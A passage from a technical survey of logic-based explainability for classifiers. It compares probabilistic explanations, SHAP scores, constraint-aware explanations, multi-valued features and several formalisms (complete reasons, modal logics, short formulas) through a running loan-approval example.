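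On perceptrons, the search is easy if all completions are equally likely, because fixing the features with the largest gains first works, as it does for minimum abductive explanations. For (1,1,1,1), fixing the income alone gives a fraction of 5/8, and fixing the home as well raises it to 1. But computing the exact fraction is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a propositional formula.

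A program can estimate the fraction to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence, by sampling about 26,500 random completions, however many features there are. It cannot determine by sampling whether a fraction almost equal to δ lies above or below it, so Subercaseaux and colleagues let the program choose a random threshold near δ, which is unlikely to be that close to the fraction. They argue that a customer who asks for a 95% guarantee won't mind getting 94.9997%. The resulting algorithm runs in polynomial time for perceptrons, which they describe as the first class of models with such a result.

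Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, extend the approach to models that return a number. Their explanation assigns weights to at most k features so that the contributions add up to the model's output. In their example, an applicant is offered an interest rate of 8%. Her low debt ratio contributes −3 points and her short credit history +11. A set of features would show that both mattered, but not that the first lowered the rate and the second raised it.

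Finding the best explanation of this kind for a neural network is at least as hard as any problem in the polynomial hierarchy. Koriche and colleagues therefore use an error that is easier to minimise, measured on random instances around the applicant. They prove that the true error is at most (1 + e^−σ)ᵏ times this one, where a larger σ keeps the random instances closer to the applicant. With five features, the factor is 32 if all instances are equally likely. It falls to about 1.3 at σ = 3, where each feature differs from the applicant's only about 5% of the time. The guarantee is much more useful for an applicant's close neighbours than for the whole input space.

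### SHAP scores

SHAP scores need even more counting. With no feature fixed, the model accepts 5/16 of the completions. Fixing the features of the applicant (1,1,1,1) one at a time, in the order x1, x2, x3, x4, raises this share to 5/8 and then to 1, where it stays, so income adds 5/16 and the home adds 3/8. If all instances are equally likely, a feature's SHAP score is its average contribution over all 24 orders. The scores are about 0.43 for income, 0.14 for the home, and 0.06 each for no debts and the guarantor.

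The exact scores add up to 11/16, because every order starts at 5/16 and ends at 1. Anyone who knows the scores can therefore work out how many instances the model accepts. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) observes that, under a mild condition, computing SHAP scores for any class of circuits is at least as hard as counting the instances those circuits accept.

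The same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for d-DNNF circuits when all instances are equally likely. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) extends it to distributions in which features are independent and each has its own probability. For these circuits, a predicate for "this feature has a higher SHAP score than that one" could be added to ExplAIner in the same way as MostPos. The counterexamples of Létoffé and colleagues would still apply, since they concern what the scores mean, not how fast they can be computed.

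### Applicants who cannot exist

Independence is a strong assumption, because a distribution of this kind can represent that 70% of applicants have an income, but not that home owners rarely have debts. AllPos and AllNeg also don't account for such connections, since they range over every combination of values.

Suppose that home owners never have debts, so the four instances with x2 = 1 and x3 = 0 are impossible. The applicant (1,0,0,1), who has an income, a guarantor and debts but no home, is rejected. Over all 16 instances, her only abductive explanation is (⊥,0,0,⊥), meaning that she has no home and has debts. The lack of a home is included only to exclude (1,1,0,0) and (1,1,0,1), the home owners with debts whom the model would accept. Under this assumption no such applicants exist, so her debts alone explain the rejection.

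Users of ExplAIner can get the shorter explanation by changing the model. To explain rejections, they make it reject all impossible instances. In the loan tree, they replace the accepting leaf after x2 = 1 with a test of x3 that accepts only if x3 = 1. The usual query then returns (⊥,⊥,0,⊥). To explain acceptances, they make the model accept all impossible instances. However, this can make the checks hard. If the constraints are an arbitrary CNF formula, even deciding whether a partial instance has a possible completion is NP-complete.

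Constraints can also make whole explanations unnecessary. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) compares explanations by their coverage, the set of instances that each one explains. Suppose another bank accepts anybody who has a home or no debts. For an applicant who has a home and no debts, each feature alone is an abductive explanation. But every home owner has no debts, so "no debts" covers everybody whom "has a home" covers, as well as people with neither debts nor a home. The paper shows that ignoring constraints can make the number of redundant explanations explode, and it proposes three new types of explanation that avoid this.

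Another option is to quantify over a sample of real applicants, which contains no impossible ones. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) studies this approach. With 10,000 applicants and 100 features, checking a weak abductive explanation takes about a million comparisons, even if the classifier is a neural network.

The drawback is that explanations can contradict one another. If the sample consists of (1,1,1,1), accepted, and (0,0,0,0), rejected, then owning a home explains the acceptance and having no income explains the rejection, but the applicant (0,1,1,1) fits both. Amgoud and colleagues prove that no method can always find an explanation within the instance, keep every explanation subset-minimal on the sample, and rule out such contradictions.

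### More than two values

Turning non-binary features into yes/no features, as the FOIL prototype does with numerical thresholds, affects which explanations are available and how long they are. Darwiche describes a decision tree that diagnoses a disease from diabetes, weight and blood type. The tree gives a positive diagnosis for Lara, who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. One abductive explanation is "diabetes and blood type A". But "diabetes and blood type A or B" also guarantees the diagnosis and is more informative.

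A partial instance over the original three features cannot express "A or B", because it either fixes the blood type or leaves it undefined. With one yes/no feature per blood type, it can express this as "neither AB nor O", but that counts as two features. This encoding also brings back the problem of impossible inputs, since everybody has exactly one blood type and 12 of the 16 combinations of these four features therefore cannot occur.

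Darwiche avoids the encoding by allowing conditions that name a set of values. Such conditions also give better advice about how to reverse a decision. With single values, one contrastive explanation is that Lara's weight and blood type must both change, but some of the six ways to change both leave the diagnosis positive. With sets of values, one explanation is that she must stop being overweight and have blood type O. Both ways of doing this reverse the diagnosis.

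When a classifier has more than two classes, merging some of them is often enough to answer a question about it. Suppose a bank can grant a large loan, grant a small loan or decline, and an applicant with a small loan asks what would get her a large one. Darwiche merges "small loan" and "decline" into one class, so any change of class means a large loan. FOIL and ExplAIner users could do the same, but they would need a different Boolean model for each way of merging the classes.

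In *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs*, Béjar, Morgado and colleagues (2023) define explanations directly for features with any domain and for sets of classes. In their example, a decision tree assigns patients to one of four classes for dengue fever, from "probable" to "non-dengue fever probable". One patient's temperature and neutrophil count are missing, so the tree can only narrow the result to "dengue likely" or "dengue probable". An explanation is a minimal set of known measurements that guarantees the result is one of these two classes. Béjar and colleagues prove that missing values do not make explanations harder to compute, and report a similar result for constraints on the inputs. In the ExplAIner preprint, Arenas and colleagues leave multi-class and non-Boolean models to future work and ask which new predicates such models would need.

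### One acceptance in three other formalisms

FOIL and ExplAIner quantify over partial instances, so the answer to "why did the model accept (1,1,1,1)?" is a partial instance such as (1,1,⊥,⊥). In Darwiche's theory the answer is a formula called the complete reason, the weakest condition built from the applicant's feature values with "and" and "or" that guarantees the decision. Here it is x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (x3 ∧ x4)), which combines both abductive explanations, x1 ∧ x2 and x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4.

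Darwiche computes the complete reason by quantifying over the applicant's feature values one at a time. If the model is a CNF formula, this means deleting every literal that is false for the applicant, which takes linear time. For (1,1,0,0), deleting x3 and x4 from x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (x2 ∨ x4) leaves x1 ∧ x2, so she got the loan because of her income and her home.

A complete reason can summarise many explanations at once, whereas an Opt-FOIL query returns one at a time. For the earlier model that accepts if at least 10 of its 20 features are 1, the complete reason for the all-1 instance is the model itself, which covers all 184,756 abductive explanations. Arenas and colleagues show how an Opt-FOIL query can request another explanation by taking the previous one as a parameter, but each further explanation needs a longer query. Darwiche's theory, however, has no query syntax for users to define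 their own notions of explanation.

Liu and Lorini (2022), in *Logics for Binary-input Classifiers and Their Explanations*, use modal logic, which has operators for "necessarily" and "possibly". In their notation, [X] means "for every allowed instance that agrees with the applicant on the features in X", and ⟨X⟩ means "for some such instance". The following formula states that income and a home are an abductive explanation:

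x1 ∧ x2 ∧ [x1,x2] accept ∧ ⟨x1⟩ ¬accept ∧ ⟨x2⟩ ¬accept

The last two conditions ensure that neither feature is enough alone. (The paper's general definition joins these conditions with "or", which would also admit (1,1,1,⊥), but the accompanying explanation requires "and".) Users can exclude home owners with debts by not allowing those instances. They can also refer to features by name, which FOIL users can do only through parameters. But the logic has no variables for explanations, so a formula that checks whether any explanation exists must list all the candidates.

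Another operator ranges over classifiers, which is useful when the applicant doesn't know exactly how the bank decides. Suppose she knows that it uses either the loan model or a model that accepts anybody with an income and no debts. Under the second model, the only abductive explanation for (1,1,1,1) is (1,⊥,1,⊥), which is not an abductive explanation under the first. She therefore knows of no abductive explanation for her acceptance. She does know that income, no debts and a guarantor are enough, because applicants with all three get the loan under both models. In *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (2022), Liu and Lorini also model what happens when somebody learns more about the classifier.

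An ExplAIner formula refers to only one model, but a user can join two candidate trees under a selector feature, as in the hardness proof for the Boolean hierarchy. If the selector is left undefined, AllPos is true only when both trees guarantee acceptance. This works for a short list of candidates, while in Liu and Lorini's framework the candidates can be all the classifiers that fit what the applicant knows.

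In *Explainability via Short Formulas*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2022) search over formulas instead. To explain an acceptance, they look for the shortest formula that is true of the applicant and guarantees acceptance whenever it is true. For (1,1,1,1) this is x1 ∧ x2, the minimum abductive explanation. They also look for the shortest formula equivalent to the model, here x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (x3 ∧ x4)). ExplAIner queries cannot return this last formula, because their answers are partial instances.

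Deciding whether a short explanation exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for arbitrary propositional formulas, but only NP-complete for acceptances by CNF formulas, where AllPos is easy to check. Jaakkola and colleagues implemented the search with answer set programming, a form of logic programming, and tested it on puzzles such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Running time grew exponentially with puzzle size, and negative answers took longer to explain than positive ones.

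### Correct but too long

Most of these formalisms guarantee that an explanation is correct, but people may still be unable to use it. Koriche and colleagues argue that abductive explanations often contain too many features. They cite psychological studies that found people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and handle only four or five interacting variables. In an invented example, six conditions are needed to guarantee a loan, including citizenship and two years of employment, while income and a low debt ratio alone are enough for 98% of applicants. Most people would probably find the shorter explanation more helpful.

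Arenas and colleagues reply that no notion of explanation is best for everybody, so users should be able to state their own. In Opt-FOIL, users can choose the order that ranks candidate explanations. However, an order may not have the effect the user expects. One of the preprint's examples is an order that disregards a feature such as gender when comparing explanations. If we disregard home ownership instead, the only answer for (1,1,1,1) is (1,1,⊥,⊥), because home ownership no longer counts towards the length of an explanation. The order thus favours explanations that use the disregarded feature. To avoid the feature, the user has to require that it be undefined, which gives (1,⊥,1,1).

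A preference order also cannot shorten the shortest explanation. In the perceptron with 1,000 features, every abductive explanation for the all-1 instance has 251 features, so a user who wants seven or fewer has to accept a weaker guarantee.
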